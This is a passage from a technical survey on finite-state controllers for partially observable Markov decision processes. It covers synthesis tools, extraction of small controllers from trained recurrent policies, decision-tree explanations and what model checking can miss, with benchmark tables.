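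|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ | 2,741 | lower | 8,223 / 42 | 18,870 / 8,100 | 6,591 / 34 | 4,805 / 8,100 |
| Hallway | 61 | lower | 15.54 / 66 | 12.55 / 1,900 | 15.46 / 86 | 12.55 / 1,800 |
| Query-s3 | 108 | higher | 502.3 / 28 | 420.1 / 12,900 | 509.5 / 26 | 511.3 / 7,700 |
| Refuel-20 | 6,834 | higher | 0.02 / 348 | 0.15 / 1,200 | 0.20 / 360 | 0.24 / 1,500 |
| Tiger-95 | 14 | higher | 7.93 / 34 | 50.38 / 58 | 31.61 / 48 | 50.38 / 58 |

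SAYNT took between 71 and 566 seconds to find the controllers in the last column. On Query-s3, a controller with 26 entries earns within half a percent of one with 7,700. On Lanes+, the small controller takes 37% more steps than the large one. On Tiger-95, the belief-based controller earns far more and is hardly any larger.

Some of the difference comes from how PAYNT's controllers use their memory. By default, they choose their next node before the next observation arrives. In one example in *Search and Explore*, the best two-node controller of this kind takes 14 steps on average. A two-node controller can reach 12 steps if its choice of node can depend on the next observation, but the default kind needs at least four nodes to do that. Allowing this dependence usually makes the search much slower, though it improved the results on two benchmarks.

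A user can stop SAYNT at any time and keep the best controllers found so far. But SAYNT can show that a controller is the best in its group only if PAYNT searches the whole group, or if the controller's value matches an independent bound, as on Lanes+.

### Learning a controller from a planner

PAYNT has trouble when a task needs a controller with more than a few nodes. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning the controller from a planner called DESPOT, which uses the agent's history to simulate possible futures and recommend the next action. Such planners handle large problems well, but nobody can check in advance what they will recommend in every situation, and running one at every step can be slow.

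Their method, CPLUS, builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata by asking questions. It rests on the idea behind the exact test for finite memory: two histories can share a node if every continuation calls for the same further actions after either of them. L* can't try every continuation, so it starts with a few and adds more when they turn out to matter. CPLUS works as follows:

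1. It asks the planner what to do after a set of short histories, each followed by a few test continuations.
2. It merges the histories that received the same answers and builds a controller with one node for each group.
3. Storm checks this controller. If it passes, CPLUS returns it.
4. If it fails, Storm lists enough bad runs to prove the failure. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the planner would have acted differently, adds a continuation that exposes the difference, and starts another round.

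Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot on a grid four cells wide and three high. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves it in place. It has to stay safe forever with a probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and keeps moving right, which takes the robot off the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Storm reports this run, and the planner would choose a different fourth move. The next controller has four nodes and moves right three times, then up and down between two safe cells. It succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so it passes the check.

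Storm checks every controller before CPLUS returns it, so any returned controller meets the specification, even if some of the planner's answers were bad. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that CPLUS will finish if the planner's answers follow some finite controller that meets the threshold with a small margin. In that case, the planner's answers must differ from at least one of the bad runs in Storm's list, since otherwise the planner would fail too, so every failed check gives CPLUS new information. Without such a planner, CPLUS may stop without finding a controller or run forever. It never proves that a controller is the smallest or the best, or that none exists.

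Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy avoids bad states forever with a probability above a given threshold, some finite controller does too, so a search for a policy that meets this type of specification can be limited to finite controllers. The result doesn't apply to the endless wait-or-commit game, in which every finite controller fails, because that game also requires the agent to keep winning.

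In the experiments, each method had ten minutes. In the hallway task below, the robot has to reach its target with a probability above 0.99 by moving right 50 times and then down. In the card games, the agent draws cards at random and has to work out which card is missing from the deck, or which one appears twice, with a probability above 0.5. CPLUS can take its advice from DESPOT or from a policy that Storm computes by belief exploration.

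| Problem | World states | PAYNT | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 50 moves | 154 | none found | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s |
| Missing card, 4 cards | 165 | 2 nodes, 0.2 s | 48 nodes, 12 s | 29 nodes, 7 s |
| Duplicate card, 4 cards | 197 | none found | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s |
| Duplicate card, 5 cards | 356 | none found | none found | none found |

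CPLUS can build controllers that are far too large for PAYNT to find, but it also builds large ones when small ones would be enough. In the missing-card game, it used 48 or 29 nodes to meet a threshold that a two-node controller can meet. It copies the planner's distinctions even when the specification doesn't require them. Belief exploration alone met the thresholds in all four problems, so CPLUS's contribution on those problems is a more compact controller.

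In a test on five random 20 × 20 grids with holes, the robot had to stay safe with a probability above 0.5. CPLUS failed on all five grids, while PAYNT found a one-node controller that met the requirement on four of them.

### Putting a price on memory

These methods all either limit the controller's size or let it grow when needed. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) gives each candidate an explicit complexity score, which can depend on its number of nodes or on any other measure of complexity. The search can then find the best controller whose score is within a limit, or the controller with the lowest score among those that meet the specification. If each node adds one to the score, the best controller for the robot at the junction with a score of at most two makes a wrong turn with probability 0.152. Keeping that probability below 0.12 requires a score of three.

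We could also subtract a penalty for each node from the controller's value. The robot turns the correct way with probability 0.8 with one node, 0.848 with two and 0.896 with three, so each extra node adds 0.048. Three nodes are best if the penalty per node is below 0.048, and one node is best if it is above. No penalty makes two nodes the only best choice, so a designer who wants a two-node controller has to limit the number of nodes instead.

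Češka and colleagues tried their approach on a maze with just over a million candidate controllers, using penalties to favour simple ones. Within seconds, they found the four that came within 2% of the optimum, whereas checking every candidate took several hours.

In this field, "budget" can also mean the cost of running an agent rather than the memory it is given. "POMDP Controllers With Optimal Budget", by Jip Spel, Svenja Stein and Joost-Pieter Katoen, looks for nearly optimal values in a parametric Markov chain. It minimises the expected reward, in this case a cost, that the agent accumulates on the way to its target (RWTH Aachen, *Paper at QEST 2022*).

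Another way to keep controllers small is to start with the simplest kind, deterministic policies with no memory, and strengthen them only a little. In *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs*, Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues (2020) write the choice of such a policy as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program can include any number of specifications, and every policy it returns provably meets them all. They then allow a restricted form of randomness, which makes the policies stronger while keeping the problem manageable.

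Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their 2022 method, inductive synthesis, on one of these problems, a 4 × 4 grid where the agent has to keep its cost low while reaching its target with a required probability. The best solution from the linear program, with some randomness and memory added, had a cost of 3.43 and took 2.8 seconds. Inductive synthesis matched that cost within a second by adding one node to a deterministic controller. Adding nine nodes lowered the cost by 4%, to 3.29, but took 389 seconds.

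## Can a trained neural policy be replaced by a small controller?

On several benchmark problems, a controller with three nodes performs almost as well as the recurrent network it imitates. To build one, a developer trains the network, records how it behaves, and fits a finite-state controller to the recordings. The agent can therefore use a large memory while it learns, and only the small controller has to be verified.

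Training the small controller directly tends to go badly. Neural training makes many small changes to a network's weights, each in a direction that slightly improves the result. When the network has to choose between a few memory nodes, a small change to a weight usually leaves the choice the same, so training gets little information about which direction is better. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) report in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that they could not train good policies with discrete memory from scratch on Atari video games, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the same games. Hudák and colleagues also tried it and found that the discrete memory hampered exploration and made learning much slower. Copying a trained network is easier because the network's own action is the right answer for every recorded history.

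### The quantised bottleneck

Koul and colleagues wanted to understand what recurrent networks use their memory for. Their method, quantised bottleneck insertion, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network many times and record its memory vectors.
2. Train an autoencoder on them, which is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Each unit in the middle layer has to output −1, 0 or 1, so *B* units have at most 3^*B* settings.
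3. Insert the autoencoder into the loop that carries the memory from one step to the next. A second autoencoder does the same for the incoming images.
4. If the score drops, train the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again, create one node for each memory setting that occurs, and record which observations lead from which node to which.
6. Merge nodes that behave identically.

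The rounding in step 2 would normally block training, for the same reason that discrete memory does. Koul and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the weight changes as if the rounding step weren't there.

The first tests used problems where the smallest correct controller is known. On three artificial tasks, the method found exactly that controller in 11 of 12 trials. Another task was to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four nodes. The method found the four-node controller with 16 units in the bottleneck, but with eight units it produced a 115-node controller that was right only 96% of the time. A narrower bottleneck can thus lead to a larger controller, because small copying errors make nodes that should be equivalent behave differently, so they can't be merged.

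The table shows the highest-scoring controller for each of six Atari games:

| Game | Network's score | Controller's score | Nodes | Distinct observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |

These are Moore machines, in which each node specifies one action. The Pong controller has one node for each of its three actions, and the next node depends only on the latest observation. As a Mealy machine it would need only one node, so it uses no memory. The Freeway and Bowling controllers do not use the screen at all, and the Freeway controller moves the player up at every step.

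An extracted controller for Breakout failed after clearing the first board, when the player has to press the fire button to continue. This situation is rare, and the autoencoders reconstructed it poorly, so the controller never pressed the button and the game timed out.

### Using a failed check to improve the controller

Koul and colleagues had no model of the games to check their controllers against. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) applied the bottleneck to POMDPs, where a model checker can test the resulting controller, and used failed checks to decide what to do next. They published a fuller version in 2021.

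The networks learn by imitation. A solver first finds a policy for an easier version of the problem, in which the agent sees the full state. That policy generates runs, and the network learns to predict the policy's actions from the observations alone. If the extracted controller fails its check, the model checker returns the pairs of world state and memory node that caused the failure.

Carr and colleagues choose between two remedies based on how random the controller's actions are in those critical pairs. They measure this by entropy, scaled from 0 when one action is certain to 1 when all actions are equally likely. If the average is above a threshold such as 0.5, the network's choices are probably arbitrary because it has been trained on too few situations of this kind. They then train it further on runs that start from the critical states. If the average is below the threshold, the network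 clearly favors particular actions, and the controller may be too coarse to reproduce its decisions, so they allow more nodes in the next extraction.

In one example, an agent starts in one of three states that look the same and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds from only one of the three states, so it reaches the goal with probability 1/3. Its choices in the other two states have zero entropy, so the procedure adds a node. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the specification.

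The automatic method did much better than an earlier one in which the researchers designed the memory by hand. On a 25 × 25 grid, a 16-node controller from the 2020 version took 35 steps on average to reach the goal, while the hand-designed controller took 531 with 24 nodes. The automatic method did less well on RockSample, a task in which a rover can give up some reward to inspect rocks before deciding whether to drill. The full state includes which rocks are good, so a policy with access to it never inspects any, and the network had no examples of inspection to copy. Carr and colleagues had to make the rover inspect the nearest rock from time to time while generating the data. On the largest version of the task, their controller earned a reward of 19.5, and a standard planner earned at least 21.5.

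*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) also uses a recurrent network to obtain controllers. Hudák and colleagues note that both methods train the network on approximate solutions computed from the model, which limits the size of the problems they can handle and the quality of the policies.

### Lexpop

Lexpop, which Hudák and colleagues published in February 2026, trains the network by trial and error instead. It has three stages.

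The network has a recurrent layer of 32 units. It learns by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes successful actions more likely in small steps. The simulator runs 256 copies of the world at once and takes its transition probabilities from the same model that the checker uses later. Training takes about 23 minutes.

To help the network learn, training uses an objective that differs from the specification. For example, the network gets an extra reward of 40 for reaching the target in problems where only the probability of getting there counts, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.995 per step, although the specifications have no discount. These changes can't distort the final result because the checker uses the original specification.

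**Extraction.** Lexpop records over a million steps of the trained network's behaviour and builds a controller in one of two ways.

The first is Alergia, an algorithm from the 1990s for learning automata from examples. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree, where histories with the same beginning share a branch, and then merges points after which the network behaved similarly. Suppose a network had learned the best policy for the robot at the junction, which is to follow the majority of three readings. After "left, right" or "right, left", it turns in the direction of the third reading, so Alergia would merge these two histories. After "left, left", it turns left whatever the third reading is, so that history would stay separate. Since the recordings are a random sample, Alergia uses a statistical test to decide whether the network's behavior after two histories differs by more than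 chance. The number of nodes depends on the data, and the designer can't easily control it.

The second way lets the designer set a maximum number of nodes. Hudák and colleagues train another network, called a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG), to predict the first network's actions. Its memory has one slot per node. At each step it calculates a score for every node, adds random noise, divides by a number called the temperature and converts the results into shares that add up to one. Suppose the scores of three nodes, with noise, are 1, 0.5 and −1. At a temperature of 1, the shares are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so the memory is a blend of nodes, and small changes to the network's weights change the blend. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares are 0.993, 0.007 and practically zero, which is almost a choice of a single node. The temperature starts high and gradually falls during training.

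To build the controller, Lexpop feeds the trained SIG network every combination of node and observation and writes down the probabilities of each action and each next node. This fills in the whole table, including combinations that never appeared in the recordings. The quantised bottleneck gives less control over the controller's size, since eight units allow up to 3⁸ = 6,561 nodes. Unlike SIG, it also has no built-in way to represent random memory updates.

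**Evaluation.** Storm builds the induced Markov chain and calculates the controller's value.

### Results on seven problems

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, the program that alternates between controller search and belief exploration, giving each about half an hour per problem. They ran SAYNT once because it gives the same result every time. They ran Lexpop ten times and averaged the middle half of the results. Higher values are better in every row, and the last three rows show probabilities of reaching a target.

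| Problem | World states | Observations | SAYNT | Neural policy (simulated) | Alergia (nodes) | SIG, three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
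| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The three-node controllers beat SAYNT on the five largest problems. On evade-n17, they reach the target with probability 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the network and 0.58 for SAYNT. SAYNT is a weak baseline at this size because it has too many beliefs and controllers to explore. It mostly keeps a memoryless policy it finds at the start.

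On rocks-16, SAYNT wins by almost 12 points, but extraction accounts for only about half a point of that gap. The neural network had learned a poor policy, and the controller copied it faithfully. On maze-10, the difference between SAYNT and the three-node controllers is not statistically significant. The copies fall 0.32 short of the neural network, and Alergia's controllers do no better with 20 nodes, so the three-node limit alone doesn't explain the loss. On both network problems, Alergia uses more nodes than SIG and gets a worse result, so how well a method uses its nodes can matter more than how many it has.

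The controllers' values are exact, but those of the neural policies are simulation averages. The 512 parallel simulations usually complete more than 2,000 episodes, and any episode still unfinished at the cut-off counts as a failure. With 2,000 episodes, the estimate for a single network that succeeds 85% of the time has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence of how much performance one extracted controller has lost. The simulations and the recordings used for extraction also handle forbidden actions differently. In the simulations, a random permitted action replaces any forbidden one the network picks, but the recordings come from a version of the network that can't pick forbidden actions. Hudák and colleagues say this slightly affected performance.

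A controller that matches the network may also be far from optimal. On network-3-8-20, where the values are negative costs, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a proven lower bound of 4.31 on the cost. The network's cost is 7.36 and the three-node controller's is 7.70. A much better policy may exist, and it may need more memory than either uses.

### Why the controller has to be deployed

Carr and colleagues point out that a proof about the extracted controller doesn't apply to the network it was copied from, because the controller is only a prediction of what the network will do.

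Even a very accurate copy can diverge from the original over a long run. If the two choose the same action on 99% of steps and disagreements occur at random, they will disagree at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. After the first disagreement, they may be in different situations, including ones that the recordings never covered.

A guarantee about the controller could be transferred to the network if someone could bound the probability that the two ever disagree during a run, because their failure probabilities can't differ by more than that. If the bound were 0.01 and the controller made a wrong turn with probability 0.104, the network would make one with probability at most 0.114. But proving such a bound means reasoning about every memory vector the network could reach, which extraction was supposed to avoid. Measuring agreement on recorded runs doesn't prove a bound, because the recordings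 can miss rare disagreements.

A developer who wants to rely on the proof therefore has to deploy the controller instead of the network. This is straightforward in these benchmarks because the observations are discrete and the controller is a lookup table. When the input is an image, as in the Atari games, a neural network still has to translate it into one of the table's observations, so the proof also depends on how well the model describes that network's mistakes.

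Some methods address the related gap between the real environment and the model used for checking. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a discrete model of a continuous environment together with a simplified copy of a trained policy. They bound the difference between the model and the environment, with a stated level of confidence. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) develops the approach further. Its guarantees carry over to the original environment when the simplified policy is in control, but here too they don't cover the original policy.

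### Is three nodes a sign of easy problems?

The evidence mostly suggests that three-node controllers succeed because these particular problems need little memory, rather than because acting well rarely takes much memory.

The node count leaves out the current observation, which can give the controller a lot of information. On evade-n17 there are about two world states per observation, so the agent sees nearly everything at each step. Its three-node controller needs an action rule for up to 474,000 combinations of node and observation. But informative observations can't fully explain why so few nodes are enough, because drone-2-8-1 has almost 600 world states per observation and a three-node controller also comes within 0.03 of the network there. The SIG controllers can also make random choices, which sometimes makes extra nodes unnecessary.

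Hudák and colleagues chose the limit of three nodes after finding that it was enough for these problems. They don't report values for one-node controllers, which would show whether the memory helps. On harder tasks, where one controller must handle many different models, they allowed up to ten nodes. In one of those tasks, they traced a loss of performance to the memory limit.

Popular benchmarks have turned out to be undemanding before. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied controllers extracted from networks for seven Atari games. At every node where the next step depended on the screen, they removed all but one branch, and no score fell. Each policy could therefore be turned into a fixed script that ignores the screen. In Pong, a 271-node script gets the same perfect score as a three-node controller that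 ignores the past. The scripts work because the games were deterministic. In Lunar Lander, a less predictable control task, one controller kept 230 of its 249 decision points after pruning.

A high score for a network with memory doesn't prove that a task needs memory either. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested simulated walking robots with some sensors hidden. In several cases, a recurrent network without access to those sensors beat a memoryless network that had access to all of them, so its advantage can't have come from recovering the missing information. They argue that a benchmark should count as a test of memory only if agents do clearly better when they see more of the state.

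One of their examples is a version of the game Battleship on a 5 × 5 grid, in which the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A deterministic controller with three nodes and two observations can aim at at most six of the 25 squares. A randomised one can aim at all 25 but will keep firing at squares it has already tried. Firing at every square in a fixed order takes about 25 nodes. A controller that records whether each square is untried, a hit or a miss would need up to 3²⁵ nodes, or about 850 billion.

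A large memory also has a drawback, which is that it can let irrelevant history influence a policy. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained networks on games in which the current screen showed everything that mattered, yet the networks' estimates of future reward still depended on much earlier screens. They also show that an unfamiliar situation can contaminate the memory and disturb a policy's actions long afterwards. A three-node controller can carry at most 1.6 bits from one step to the next, so it has little room for irrelevant history, although it can still keep the wrong information.

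For a particular problem, a developer can extract controllers of increasing size and see where their values level off. When Carr and colleagues did this in 2021, the gains stopped at about two nodes on a 4 × 4 navigation grid and became small between six and eight nodes on most of their other problems. The levelling-off point depends on the network as well as the problem, because extra nodes don't improve a copy if the network never learned to use the information they could store.

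## Are small controllers easier for people to understand?

A controller with few nodes can still be hard to understand. Researchers use "interpretable" for at least three properties: having few nodes, having short rules inside each node, and having nodes whose meaning a person can state. A controller can have any of these without the others.

The three-node controller for the robot at the junction is easy to understand because its nodes mean "left ahead", "level" and "right ahead", and the rule inside each one fits in a few words. An agent that acts on every thousandth step needs a thousand nodes, but it is also easy to follow because each node is a step number. A controller with only three nodes can still be hard to understand if the rules inside them are very long.

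### Few nodes, long tables

A controller needs one entry in its action table and one in its update table for every combination of node and observation. With |*N*| nodes and |*Z*| observations, the two tables have up to 2 × |*N*| × |*Z*| entries in total.

On evade-n17, the benchmark with the most observations in the Lexpop experiments by Hudák and colleagues, the agent can receive about 158,000 different observations. A three-node controller can have one action entry and one update entry for each combination of node and observation, which makes up to about 948,000 entries. Reading them all at one per second, eight hours a day, would take 33 days. Because the controller is randomised, each entry can hold several numbers. An action entry gives probabilities for up to seven actions, and an update entry gives probabilities for the three nodes.

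A controller's node count is a poor guide to how much a person has to read. On maze-10, which has 22 observations, the controllers that Lexpop extracted with the Alergia algorithm average 20 nodes and so have about 440 action entries. That is roughly a thousandth of the number for the three-node controller.

### Writing the rules as decision trees

People usually draw a controller as a few circles joined by arrows, which leaves out the tables. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) keep the circles and replace the tables with decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The method works best when an observation has separate features, such as the battery level and whether there is a wall to the left, because each question can then be about one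 feature.

For each memory node, the method builds one tree for the action and another for the next node:

1. List every observation together with the right answer. In some controllers the next node depends on the observations before and after the action, and the list then needs a row for each such pair.
2. Find the question that best separates rows with different answers. The best question is the one that leaves the answers in each group with the lowest entropy.
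3. Split the rows by that question and repeat the process on each part, until every group has a single answer.

These trees keep splitting until they reproduce the tables exactly, whereas trees in machine learning normally stop early so that they generalise to new data. The controller therefore behaves as it did before, loses no reward and keeps any guarantee established by model checking.

Azeem and colleagues illustrate the result with a mouse in a maze. Passages lead down from the left end, middle and right end of a five-cell corridor, and the cheese is at the bottom of the middle passage. The mouse starts in one of the passages and senses only which directions are open. Its controller has two nodes. In the starting node, the mouse goes up its passage and then left along the corridor until it recognises the left end or the middle. The controller then switches to the other node, in which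 the mouse goes right until it reaches the middle and then down to the cheese. We could label the nodes "lost" and "knows the way". Inside a passage, the mouse senses the same thing in both nodes, but it goes up when lost and down when it knows the way.

The action tree for the starting node has two questions. If the way left is open, the mouse goes left. Otherwise, if the way down is open, it goes up. The second rule is short and correct, but it looks absurd until the reader realises that an open way down and a blocked way left indicate a passage. The algorithm picks questions that separate rows efficiently, and these need not match the reason for an action.

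The table gives some of the sizes that Azeem and colleagues report. A tree's size is the total number of its questions and final answers, added up over all the memory nodes.

| Problem | Memory nodes | Action table (rows) | Action trees (size) | Update table (rows) | Update trees (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuel (N=6) | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| avoid (N=6) | 9 | 447 | 209 | 121,837 | 1,381 |
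| evade (N=7) | 30 | 1,085 | 758 | 477,329 | 9,226 |
| rocks (N=4) | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |
| rocks-16 | 2 | 2,621 | 826 | 2,774 | 4 |
| network-prio-2-8-20 | 1 | 4,896 | 429 | 4,912 | 1 |

On 11 problems where the controller has to reach its goal with probability 1, the trees for actions are on average 1.7 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for updates are 13.5 times smaller. On 29 other problems, the averages are 1.7 and 5.5. Three of those 29 controllers have only one memory node, so a single instruction to stay there replaces the whole update table. Without them, the average for updates falls to about 3.8. Building the trees for the first 11 problems took less than six minutes in total, compared with 94 minutes for finding the controllers.

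A large reduction in size can still leave far too much to read. On the evade problem, the update trees are 52 times smaller than the table, but they contain more than 9,000 questions and answers. On rocks (N=4), the action trees are larger than the table they replace. A reader can skip the lower layers of a tree, since the questions near the top usually matter most, but the remaining layers describe the controller only approximately.

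Exact trees would probably save less space for Lexpop's three-node controllers. A tree saves space when many observations share exactly the same entry, but a neural network tends to give each observation slightly different probabilities. A designer could round the probabilities first, but the model checker would then have to evaluate the new controller.

### From correct rules to an explanation

Azeem and colleagues also tried to explain some of the controllers in plain English. In the refuel problem, a rover has to cross a slippery grid from one corner to the opposite corner without running out of fuel. Under the trees for the starting node, the rover moves one step south, one step east, north until it meets a wall, and then west until it meets a wall, refuelling whenever it can. Eventually it slips on both of the first two moves and reaches a second fuel station. There the controller switches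 to another node, and the rover heads south and then east to the goal.

The researchers could read correct statements about single moves from the trees, but they had to work out for themselves that the rover was going in circles until it reached the second station. They could not work this out from the original tables, which had 555 rows for the updates alone. They judged their understanding by whether they had an "aha" moment, a test they describe as subjective.

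A four-node controller for diagnosing and treating heart disease was harder to explain. Its starting node makes sense. It orders an electrocardiogram, follows up with more tests or medication, and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. But other nodes choose at random, and one of them picks angioplasty with probability 0.57 and medication with probability 0.43. The planner had not explored these parts of the problem and had fallen back on a randomised rule. A tree can display that rule clearly, but there is no medical reason for the probabilities. Azeem and colleagues suggest combining such a controller with human expertise.

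### What researchers learned from the Atari machines

Koul and colleagues extracted controllers from game-playing networks. Readers can see at a glance from these controllers that the Pong policy didn't use its memory and that the Freeway and Bowling policies didn't use the screen input. The Bowling controller plays an opening sequence of moves and then repeats a loop, a pattern that is hard to notice from watching the game.

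Findings like these are useful to an evaluator because a policy that ignores the screen will probably fail if the game stops being perfectly predictable. They don't require knowing what any node stands for, and a program could detect either pattern in a table with a million entries.

The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations, and Koul and colleagues did not work out what the nodes mean. Each observation is a code that an autoencoder assigns to a group of screens. To understand a rule such as "code 17 leads to node 4", a reader would first have to find out what the screens assigned code 17 have in common.

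Danesh and colleagues then found that making a machine as small as possible can make it harder to understand. Standard minimisation merges nodes whose future behaviour is the same, even if a person would see no connection between the situations they represent. In the smallest Pong machine, one node covered several frames that looked quite different to the researchers.

They therefore started from the large, unmerged machines and simplified only the drawing. For example, they replaced each long, unbranched chain of nodes with a single arrow marked with its length. They then removed branches that made no difference to the score. For Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip up to a certain height, this produced a four-node machine that the researchers could explain. The controller pushes one way until the lower link stops rising, then pushes the other way, to build up momentum.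 The fully minimised machine had only three nodes, each connected to all the others, and the researchers could never describe how it worked.

In Pong, a machine with 384 nodes contained only one real decision, a choice between three sequences of moves at the start of each point. The screens that led to different choices were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned to respond to this difference although it didn't need to. A tool that highlights influential parts of the image marked the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. Without the machine, a person could easily have concluded that the policy was tracking the ball for a good reason.

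The method worked less well on harder tasks. In Lunar Lander, most decision points survived pruning. The distance to the ground mattered at most of the decision points the researchers examined, but they found no concise description of the whole machine. Full minimisation reduced the machine from 1,389 nodes to 19, and its score fell from 205 to 147. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with added randomness, different runs had few nodes in common, and the machines were not easy to analyse.

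### Labelling nodes with beliefs

Another way to give nodes a meaning is to choose the meanings first. In RECAP, the method by Kutay and colleagues for choosing what to remember, each node stands for a representative belief about the world. A node in the baby example could have the label "3% chance that the baby is hungry", which is easy to understand. But a belief has one probability for each world state, so a label would have 39 numbers on the 4x5x2 grid and 314,000 on a problem as large as evade-n17. A designer would have to summarise such a long label, for instance by adding up the probabilities of all states in which an obstacle is close.

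We can also compute labels like this for a controller built by any other method. The induced Markov chain gives the probability of each pair of world state and memory node, and from these we can calculate how likely each world state is when the controller is in a given node. For example, when the robot with three nodes arrives at the junction, just before the last reading, the probability that left is correct is 94% in the node "left ahead", 50% in "level" and 6% in "right ahead".

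These labels can mislead when a node combines different situations. The two-node robot remembers only whether both corridor readings were "left". If they were, the probability that left is correct is again 94%. In the other node it is 27%. That is an accurate average, but a robot with a full record of its readings would put the probability at 50% if they disagreed and 6% if both were "right". RECAP's labels are approximate too, because the controller moves to whichever node has the closest belief. No one seems to have tested how well people understand controllers labelled this way.

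### Evidence from human readers

There is little evidence from people other than the researchers, and the most relevant experiment concerns specifications rather than controllers. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time. Each participant judged 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag, deciding whether every plan that met the requirement would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

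On average, participants answered correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. Whether a requirement appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did complexity, though the range was fairly narrow, from 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Participants tended to approve what they read. When a requirement allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, and they felt almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

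Reading a requirement differs from reading a controller because it involves thinking about every plan that might satisfy the requirement, whereas a controller describes a single way of behaving. But the experiment tested two of the remedies proposed for controllers, decision trees and smaller size, and found no clear benefit from either. Earlier user studies, however, support the common view that people find decision trees easier to follow than linear formulas. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

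More recent studies test people, but not on how well they follow a controller's memory. *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both replace a trained policy with a simpler one and use the same two tasks. In one, participants see selected Atari states alongside the simple policy and predict the agent's action. In the other, they watch clips of both policies and rate how much they trust each one. The prediction task would suit small controllers well, but participants would have to follow the memory over several steps, not just look up one action. The ratings measure trust, which can be high even if the policy is faulty.

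In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people predict what others would do next in a grid world. Their program explains observed behaviour by writing short scripts with internal states, and it predicted human players about as accurately as the participants did. This suggests that short scripts can capture much of everyday behaviour. But the participants based their predictions on watching behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether reading a controller would have helped them.

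Without human tests, it is also hard to tell how much reward a controller must give up to become easier to understand. Researchers can easily measure size and reward, and so report that cutting the Lunar Lander machine to 19 nodes lowered its reward by 58 points. Those measurements don't show whether the smaller machine was easier to understand, and of the two Acrobot machines, the smaller was the one nobody could explain. A direct test would plant a fault in a policy, show the policy to some readers as a table, to others as decision trees and to others as recorded runs, and count how many in each group find the fault. No study seems to have done this for finite-state controllers.

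## What can a successful check still miss?

The three-node robot at the junction passed its check because its probability of making a wrong turn was 0.104, below the limit of 0.12. That probability was calculated for a sensor that points the correct way 80% of the time. If the real sensor is right only 75% of the time, the same controller makes a wrong turn with probability 0.156, which is above the limit.

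Model checking proves that a controller meets a specification in a model. The controller can still fail in practice if the world behaves differently from the model, the sensors are worse than assumed, the agent can store information somewhere the model leaves out, or the specification omits something that matters.

### When the real world is one of many

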